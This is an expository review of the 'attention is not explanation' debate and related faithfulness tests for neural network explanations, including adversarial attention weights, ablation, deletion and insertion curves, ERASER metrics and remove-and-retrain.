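Here $S$ is a random set of $n$ inputs, $x^{\setminus S}$ is the text with baseline values in place of those inputs, and $\phi_j$ is the importance that the explanation assigns to input $j$. To test attention, one would set $\phi_j = \alpha_j$. The measure is an ordinary correlation, so it depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their order. With $n$ of 2 or more, the test sometimes removes "dull" and "boring" together and so detects redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses. The result still depends on which baseline values replace the removed words.

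The 2019 tests were lenient in one respect. Both measures of importance ignored the sign of a word's effect, so a word that pushed strongly against the prediction counted as important, and high attention on it counted as faithful. Liu and colleagues criticize both sides of the dispute for this.

### Would other weights have given the same prediction?

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace created counterfactual weights by randomly shuffling the learned ones among the words 100 times. They kept the hidden states and the classifier the same and recorded the median change in the output. If a prediction depends on one heavily weighted word, moving that weight elsewhere should usually change the prediction. In many texts, shuffling made little difference to the output, even when one word had held a large share of the weight.

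Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that calls the film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlights "waste". Shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

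They found such weights by optimisation. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of adversarial weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, as far as possible from the learned weights $\hat\alpha$ and from one another:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to } \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

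The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. In practice they heavily penalized weights that exceeded the limit, then counted only those that stayed within it.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of weights are from their average $\bar\alpha$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac12\sum_t \alpha_{1t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{1t}}{\bar\alpha_t} + \tfrac12\sum_t \alpha_{2t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{2t}}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

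The divergence is 0 for identical weights. If the two sets put weight on entirely different words, each nonzero weight is twice the average of the two sets' weights for that word, and the divergence reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the weights for "the film was dull" are 0.11 on "film" and 0.81 on "dull", swapping those two weights gives a divergence of 0.30.

Jain and Wallace often found adversarial weights that differed from the learned weights by nearly the maximum possible amount. Such weights were harder to find when the learned weights concentrated on one word, but the effect was weak.

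The discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the adversarial weights had to stay close to the learned ones. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words almost determine the positive class, so the predicted probability drops when weight moves away from them. For patients without diabetes, the adversarial weights could differ much more from the learned ones. In the table of correlations, τ is lower for patients with diabetes, even though the weights had more effect on their predictions. The summaries average 1,858 words, so τ mostly reflects how the words that don't matter are ranked.

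The limit of 0.01 is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to the probability and not to the score. At a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.01 allows the score to move by only 0.04. In the "waste" review, with a probability of 0.01, the score is about −4.6, and the limit allows any score below about −3.9. So weights that give almost the same probability may give quite a different score. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know why the review came out negative, but it makes adversarial weights easier to find for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

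### Can one separate the weights from the model?

In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recall that the dispute started with blog posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the counterfactual weights, the use of rank correlation and missing baselines. Jain replied, and he and Wallace revised their paper. When Wiegreffe and Pinter later published their own paper, they called the correlation experiments "convincing" and concentrated on the counterfactual ones.

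Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights can't be treated as separate from the rest of the model. The component that computes them is trained together with the encoder and the classifier, and each part learns to work with the others. The weights looked like an explanation because the model had learned to attend to those words, and that reason no longer applies once someone overwrites them. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them. They concede that these adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component.

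Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that one prediction can have several explanations. Many weightings may give the same score, but the model still learned one of them. An alternative weighting can be harmless, as in the question-answering examples. In one, the question is where Sandra is, and the text says that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the adversarial weights in such examples pick another occurrence of the right word, so it is unsurprising that the answer stays the same.

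According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary of his reply, Jain agreed on both points but asked why people show heat maps of a handful of texts if only the attention component as a whole is meaningful. He also asked whether the weights show which cause the model used, if several can be valid. The later tests mostly address other questions, and Jain's second question remains a problem for anyone who treats a heat map as the reason for a single prediction.

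Counterfactual weights have since been used in training too. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski et al. (2026) draw random weights while training a model to analyse emotional behaviour from faces. They train the difference between the outputs with the learned and random weights to predict the correct label. Because this training makes the output depend on the weights, shuffling the weights should change the model's output substantially. That alone would not show that each weight matches the influence of its region of the face.

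### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights that faithfully explain predictions should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful outside the model that produced them. They tested for these properties on classification datasets from the earlier study, using the same recurrent architecture.

To see whether attention was necessary, they trained the model again with all attention weights fixed equal. The table compares this uniform-attention baseline with the ordinary model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most positive cases with few false alarms.

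| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and drop the two news datasets from their other tests, but keep SST as a borderline case. This weakens the earlier evidence somewhat, because 20 Newsgroups had produced the lowest correlations with gradients. But tasks that don't need attention don't always produce low correlations. AG News had the smallest loss, and its correlations of 0.42 and 0.35 were about as high as those for IMDb.

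The baseline also shows only that a network can do without attention, while a user would want to know whether a network trained with attention ignores it. With equal weights, the encoder trains afresh and can learn to select words itself, for example by making the hidden states of uninformative words small. Testing whether a trained network ignores its attention would require putting equal weights into that network without retraining it, which is closer to what Jain and Wallace did by shuffling the weights.

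### How much do weights vary between training runs?

To judge whether adversarial attention weights are strange, we need to know how much attention weights differ between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight different random seeds, which set its starting values, and compared the resulting attention weights with the original model's.

On SST, the weights hardly changed from one random seed to another, even though the model could do almost as well without them. For patients without diabetes, changing only the random seed produced widely different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the adversarial weights for this class less impressive because ordinary retraining produces much of the same variation.

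The same result can also count against heat maps, however. A doctor who retrained the model and got a different map for the same patient would have the problem Jain and Wallace described, even though no one had searched for a misleading map. The two runs may have learned to use different evidence, in which case both maps could be accurate, but we can't determine whether this happened just by comparing seeds.

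Researchers still use such comparisons to check findings about attention. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeats its analysis of attention heads on nine versions of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. This tests whether heads that help with ambiguous words emerge at similar times and places in each version.

### Can a whole model learn different weights?

To meet their own objection to the search for weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. Each adversary $a$ learned to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ while keeping its attention weights away from the original ones. For each text the loss was

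$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention weights differ and less on keeping the predictions the same. A trained adversary has much less freedom than the earlier search because one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text. For a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier method could move all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

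The adversaries still succeeded. For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose weights diverged from the original weights by more than 0.4 on average. For comparison, swapping the weights of "film" and "dull" gave a divergence of 0.30.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Mean change in prediction | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
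| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter picked these models by their test scores, which makes the models look slightly better than they are, but the full results show the same pattern. With $\lambda = 0$, when the IMDb adversary was trained only to copy the original model's predictions, its predictions differed from the original's by 0.011 on average. Raising the divergence from 0.04 to 0.41 increased this difference only to 0.014. Another IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, however, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score of the model with equal weights.

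Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the divergence. If the curve stays flat and rises only near the maximum divergence, the weights are easy to manipulate. Most of their curves had this shape, which they say lends support to the earlier claim. They also say the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated the effect, because it reached high divergence with a smaller change in predictions than any trained adversary needed. The positive class of Diabetes came closest to the opposite shape, with predictions changing early. In an article for AIhub, Wiegreffe and Pinter write that different weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, which describes Diabetes better than IMDb.

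The runs with $\lambda = 0$ also provide some evidence in favour of attention. The loss in these runs has no term for the attention weights, yet the adversaries' weights ended up close to the original ones, with divergences between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. Copying the predictions seems to lead to similar attention unless something pushes the model away from it. The similarity would be weaker evidence if the two models started from the same values.

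An adversary is a different network, though, and its weights may accurately describe how it reaches the same answers differently. The experiment shows that predictions and good test scores do not determine the weights, but the original model's weights could still describe that model accurately.

### Do the weights help a simpler network?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also took the attention weights from the recurrent model and gave them to a network that processes each word separately. This network learned everything else but had to use those weights in both training and testing. If the learned weights identify informative words, they should help a network that cannot use context. The last row of the table shows the score from labeling every text positive, computed from the class sizes in the test sets.

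| Weights given to the word-level network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| No network, every text called positive | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

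The recurrent model's attention weights improved the word-level network's performance on every dataset, and by more than the weights that network learned itself. On Diabetes they raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753, close to the full recurrent model's 0.775. This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary weights. Adversarial weights led to much lower scores than the recurrent model's weights on three of the four datasets. On SST, the network scored lower with them than it would have by labeling every sentence positive.

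Anemia is the exception, where the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter point to its large share of positive cases, which tend to contain a few words that strongly indicate the label and are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's weights were also somewhat closer to the original ones than on the other datasets, with a divergence of 0.58 against more than 0.61. This difference looks too small to explain much by itself, and Diabetes has strongly indicative words too. For Anemia, at least, the test does not separate the original weights from a very different set.

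On IMDb, the adversary that supplied the weights was as accurate as the original model, with an F1 of 0.905, but its weights made the word-level network perform worse. The adversary's attention had probably shifted to positions whose hidden states contained information from other words, which a recurrent classifier can use but a word-level network cannot. So a recurrent model can classify well even when its heat map highlights the wrong words, and its test score won't reveal the problem. Other researchers have since deliberately trained models whose attention hides what they use.

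The test also doesn't establish faithfulness, because it shows only that the weights tend to fall on words that go with the correct label. A network could put weight on such words and still base a particular prediction on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that success on the test fulfils "a certain sense of explainability".

### Does changing the weights reveal a cause?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue that attention is not a causal explanation. They use the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Testing this requires what they call a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant ones fixed. For example, if A affects both B and C, and B also affects C, an experimenter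 must hold B fixed to measure A's direct effect on C.

Grimsley and colleagues argue that neither Jain and Wallace's counterfactual weights nor Serrano and Smith's (2019) experiments, which set weights to zero, are surgical, because attention is one part of a larger system and works on the results of many earlier calculations that the experiments leave out. They see the same point in Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the weights had been cut off from the rest of the model. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations, whatever the results of a particular experiment.

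This objection seems too strong. Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing the hidden states or the classifier, and in their model the weights can affect the output only through the weighted sum. In Woodward's framework, an intervention normally cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as theirs did. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about how the output depends on the weights, given the hidden states. It doesn't support a causal claim about the words, because changing a word changes both the hidden states and the weights, so the worry about surgical interventions does apply there.

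Grimsley and colleagues also object that changing the weights doesn't change the output smoothly, especially when the output is a category. That can be true of the predicted label, but Jain and Wallace measured probabilities, which vary smoothly with the weights.

Researchers have still pursued causal explanations inside networks. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes interchange interventions, which replace an internal component's value with the value it takes on another input to see how the output changes. Because the network computed the replacement value itself, this method partly answers the complaint about weights that no model would produce.

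Two of their other points hold up better. An unintuitive explanation may be correct, so adversarial weights aren't false just because they look strange. Explanations that only sound causal can also do harm, because people who contest a decision may waste effort changing factors that made no difference to it. Grimsley and colleagues recommend explanations that don't trace causes, such as the proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once. The algebra of equivalent weightings is arguably one of these. It explains why many heat maps fit one score, but it can't be used to identify which words mattered in a given review.

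### What the two sides came to accept

The claims in both papers are narrower than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace grant that several plausible explanations may exist for one prediction. They would want a model to highlight all of them, but accept that one sufficient explanation may satisfy others. They also limit their conclusions mainly to recurrent encoders and a few common forms of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and say this should concern anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They think it does not affect work on plausible explanations.

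In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that the answer depends on the dataset and the model, and that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They do not claim to have a decisive test, and they say that without a ground truth for faithfulness, researchers have to convince readers that their criteria are meaningful. An early rise in the curves from the trained adversaries suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate, but the predictions change little throughout and the results vary a good deal between seeds, so a sceptic could still read the curves as evidence against attention.

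The Diabetes dataset comes closest to meeting the conditions, because attention improved the model most there and the weights for the positive class were hard to change. Yet a trained adversary matched the original F1 with an average divergence of 0.41. That average covers all the test patients, about 80% of whom did not have diabetes. The weights were easy to change for those patients, so a heat map may be worth reading mainly when the model finds the disease.

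## What happens when attended inputs or their weights are removed?

Researchers use "ablation" for three procedures, only two of which are relevant to faithfulness. The first removes the attention module and retrains the network. A drop in accuracy shows that the module was useful but, like the uniform-attention baseline, doesn't show which words the original network relied on. The second sets chosen attention weights to zero in a trained network to measure how much the later layers depend on the vectors those weights multiply. The third removes inputs, such as words or image patches, and reruns the whole network to measure how much the prediction depends on those inputs.

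Zeroing a word's attention weight and deleting the word can give different results, because hidden states combine information from several words. If the weight on "dull" is zeroed, the other hidden states still contain whatever information they had about it. Deleting the word removes that information too and changes all the weights. So the network may have relied on a word even if zeroing its weight doesn't change the prediction.

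### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, zeroed attention weights in trained text classifiers. The classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the rating given with an IMDB, Amazon or Yelp review. Half of the 24 models had one attention layer over all the words. The other half were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and another that combined those vectors. In the hierarchical models, they tested only the weights on sentences. Models of each design used a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes each item only with its close neighbours, or no encoder.

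For each text, they removed the item with the largest weight, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the classification layer. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. They then did the same with a randomly chosen item.

In the vast majority of texts, removing the top item changed the class probabilities more than removing the random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This supports attention less than it seems to, because the effect of a removal depends partly on the weight itself. By the deletion formula given earlier, removing an item changes a score by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the gap between the item's value effect and the score. That factor is 1 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, so with equal gaps, removing the heavier item changes the score about nine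 times as much. Even so, in many texts the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4 and the two removals had almost the same effect.

The table shows how often a removal changed the predicted label in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders. The middle columns come from adding and subtracting the published percentages, so they may be off by 0.1 percentage points.

| Dataset | Sentences per text | Largest weight removed | Random weight removed | Neither changes the label |
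|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.3% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 87.7% |

Removing the largest weight changed the label two to five times as often as removing a random one. But in at least 84% of texts neither removal changed the label, even though these models usually assigned weights to only a handful of sentences. Serrano and Smith suspect that the evidence is often spread across several sentences, since a question about sport may mention sport more than once, and any one mention is enough to classify it. A change of label is also a coarse measure, because the model's confidence in a label can fall a lot before the label changes.

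### Removing weights until the label changes

Because evidence can be spread across several items, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, in order of claimed importance, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. A text with $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets, too many to search for the smallest set that changes the label, so they compared four rankings with each other: a random one, the attention weights, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and the weight multiplied by that gradient. In the notation above, the gradient is close to the value effect $u_t$, and the product is close to the contribution $\alpha_t u_t$.

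Ranking inputs by attention weight often changed the label with fewer removals than a random ranking, but it did much worse than ranking them by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

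The gradient ranking ignores the size of the attention weights, so it is surprising that it beats ranking by weight. The sign of the gradient is probably part of the reason. The gradient ranking starts with evidence for the prediction, while an attention ranking may start with evidence against it, and removing that evidence only strengthens the prediction. The weights still add useful information, however. When Serrano and Smith removed just one item, the top item by gradient changed fewer labels than the top item by attention in 14 of the 24 models, but the top item by the product of gradient and attention weight changed more labels than the top item by attention in all 24.

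They were most surprised by how late the label changed. The models with one attention layer often computed weights for hundreds of words, only a few of which can have large weights, yet the label often stayed the same until many of the small weights had been removed too. The label changed much sooner with convolutional encoders and sooner still without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention also did about as well as the gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their averaging encoder. However, the one-layer models without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on the four datasets than those with a recurrent encoder.

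The late flips probably occur, again, because a recurrent encoder mixes information from different words. They are good evidence of that mixing, but not evidence that the network ignored the words with large weights.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They excluded texts whose label never changed, even when a vector of zeros replaced the whole weighted sum. They also tested only classification and only the last attention layer. Counting changed outputs would be of little use in translation, because almost any removal would change some word.

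### Deletion and insertion curves

Removing the inputs themselves avoids the problem of mixed hidden states. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly and the area is large.

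They wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. A network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. If we score heat maps by how well they match a box that people drew around the car, a map that correctly marks the road will lose points.

As an example of a deletion curve for text, suppose a classifier gives "the film was dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and gives any review without "dull", including an empty one, a probability of 0.55. The table shows the probability after each removal. The area is calculated under straight lines joining these points.

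| Order of removal | 0 words | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention weight ("dull" first) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Random order (average) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| "dull" last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

When words are removed in random order, "dull" goes first in a quarter of the orders, so the average after one removal is $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.55 = 0.85$. Attention beats the random order by 0.15, the most that any ranking could achieve with this classifier. The area of 0.60 is hard to interpret without that comparison, because no ranking could bring it near zero. The curve depends only on the order of removal, so a weight of 0.28 on "dull" and 0.24 on each of the other words would produce the same curve as 0.81 on "dull", though the two heat maps would look very different.

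A slow decline in the predicted probability can have the same deletion area as a sudden drop, so the area alone doesn't show how many pixels must be removed before a classifier stops recognizing an object. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. That would be exact if the probability stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0.

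### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion and insertion score a ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, instead score a chosen set of words $r$, which they call a rationale. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

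Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the model receives everything except the rationale, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only the rationale, and despite the name it should be low. For the classifier in the table, "dull" has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0, while "film" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.40. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) keeps this convention, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

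The two measures give conflicting results when evidence is redundant. In a review that calls a film "dull and boring", the word "dull" may be sufficient without being comprehensive. To test attention weights, one can use the $k$ words with the largest weights as the rationale. A larger $k$ will usually improve both scores, so a fair comparison must use the same $k$ for every method.

ERASER also includes rationales marked by people, and DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with these as a separate property, plausibility. The separation is necessary because comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out that a rationale can closely resemble the human one and still score badly on both.

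### Strange inputs and replacement values

All of these tests have a serious weakness. Removing parts of an input takes information away from the network, but it also makes the input unlike anything in the training data. Such out-of-distribution inputs include a one-word review, a photograph with grey holes, and a skeleton whose joints are set to zero, in a pose no body could take.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this can matter. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information a classifier needs, so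 much of the original drop probably occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on. A heat map can therefore get a good deletion score by highlighting pixels whose removal disrupts the network, whether or not the prediction depended on them.

No replacement for a removed input is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval patch of image on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The team chose blur for insertion tests, which gradually restore pixels, because it raised every method's scores there. For deletion tests, which gradually remove pixels, they chose a constant value.

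Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, show how much can depend on this choice. They compared five explanation methods, none of them attention, but the procedure would be the same for attention weights. Each method ranked the moments of a time series. Baer and colleagues then replaced moments in that order and in the reverse order, and averaged the difference in the predicted class's probability over $m$ steps:

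$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(P_i^{\text{least important first}} - P_i^{\text{most important first}}\right)$$

A positive degradation score means that the moments ranked as important did matter more. On the Wafer dataset, when values were replaced with zero, occlusion scored highest of the five methods at 0.278, while Gradient SHAP scored 0.050. With random noise instead, Gradient SHAP scored highest at 0.177 and occlusion lowest at −0.204. The classifier and data were the same both times, so a researcher who tried only one replacement could have recommended either method, depending on which replacement they chose.

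### Tests that work for only one class

The averages in such tests can also hide large differences between classes. Baer and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half the gap between the two classes' average scores:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac12\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|$$

The sample had the same number of series from each class, so the corrected score is the average for the worse class. On FordA, a dataset of sensor readings, occlusion with zero replacement had an average of 0.205 and a corrected score of −0.001. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. The overall average does not show that the test worked well for one class and not at all for the other.

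Their explanation is that a classifier learns to associate certain values with a class. If it associates a flat line at zero with class 0, then replacing the important moments with zeros can strengthen a prediction of class 0, however good the ranking is. Consistent with this, the best replacement constant on the two Ford datasets was often 0.5 rather than 0.

*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) describes the Ford task as detecting anomalies. Another possibility, then, is that a classifier predicts "no anomaly" because it found no sign of one, so there is nothing to remove. In the 2019 dispute, weights on the Diabetes dataset similarly mattered mainly when the model found the disease. Baer and colleagues' results don't rule out this explanation, and if it is right, a better replacement value would not help much.

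Schlegel and Keim expected a single replacement strategy to be insufficient, and tried 16. Baer and colleagues report that on most datasets, no more than 60% of the samples changed their label under any of these strategies. Trying several strategies is still worthwhile because it would have exposed the reversal on Wafer, but samples whose labels never change remain uninformative.

### Retraining after removal

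Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of strange inputs with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top share with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured accuracy. They repeated this for several shares, training five networks for each. If accuracy fell faster than it did after random removal, the top-ranked pixels were informative. Several popular gradient-based ranking methods did no better than random.

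Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the test is then of a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own artificial example suggests that the reverse inference is unsafe. Each data point has 16 features,

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, 16)$$

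and its label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four of the $a_i$ are non-zero, so only four features carry the signal $z$. All 16 carry the much stronger noise $\eta$. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, a linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining. With retraining, it lost none until the informative features began to go. They count the early loss as an error of the test without retraining.

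But a linear model can use the twelve other features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the four informative ones. The original model probably depended on those twelve, in which case the early loss was real. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. Retraining therefore measures whether a network could predict well without certain inputs, but a faithful explanation has to identify the inputs that this network used.

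Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. With three of the methods it tested, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The two best methods produced smooth heat maps, and when the researchers smoothed the map from their own method, its score became similar to theirs. Scattered missing pixels are presumably easier to infer from their neighbours than a solid block is, so the test may reward smoothness rather than faithfulness.

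*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by these scores alone can mislead, because the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the model or the explanation. It recommends also reporting how much each heat map varies from pixel to pixel. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found problems with replacing pixels with one fixed value. One risk is that the shape of the removed area reveals the answer. If a heat map always covers the bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole.

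### Keeping the same amount of text

Another remedy is to make the removal gentler. A test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to its importance score, and otherwise replaces it with zeros. If the scores are faithful, the output should stay close to the original. The comprehensiveness version reverses the probabilities, so the output should change a lot. In both versions, a higher test score is better.

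Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours methods that give high scores to many words. On IMDb reviews with the large language model Llama-3.1-8B, random importance scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. The random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052 for attention), largely because they left more of the review in the model's input.

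Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\gamma$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $T$ words:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\gamma} = \pi$$

The weights for "the film was dull" were 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. Keeping half of the words on average requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.36, which gives survival probabilities of 0.31, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.93. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method keeps two words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

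With the correction, attention weights from Llama's last layer averaged 0.493 for sufficiency over five datasets, compared with 0.427 for random scores and 0.505 for the best method. For comprehensiveness, attention averaged 0.768, slightly below random scores at 0.779. But BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, dominates the comprehensiveness averages because its scores are several times larger than those for most of the other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and random scores average 0.50. Huang and Chan's method, which has the best overall average at 0.919, drops to 0.55.

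They also distinguish two versions of the test. In the first, the network recomputes its attention weights after each removal. In the second, it keeps the weights it computed for the full text, so any change comes mainly from losing the content of the removed words. The figures above are for the first version. The second is arguably the fairer test of a heat map, because a heat map shows only the weights for the full text.

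Huang and Chan concede that controlling the amount of text still leaves the inputs unnatural, since ordinary text never contains embeddings of zeros. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. They don't know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

### Interventions that the training covers

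Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the problem of strange inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable by design. In their definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking words, and a tolerance $\xi$. It must meet two conditions. Agreement requires that the explanation predict what each intervention does to the output score,

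$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the predicted one. Validity requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned by restoring words that a mask token had replaced at random, so a masked word is a familiar input.

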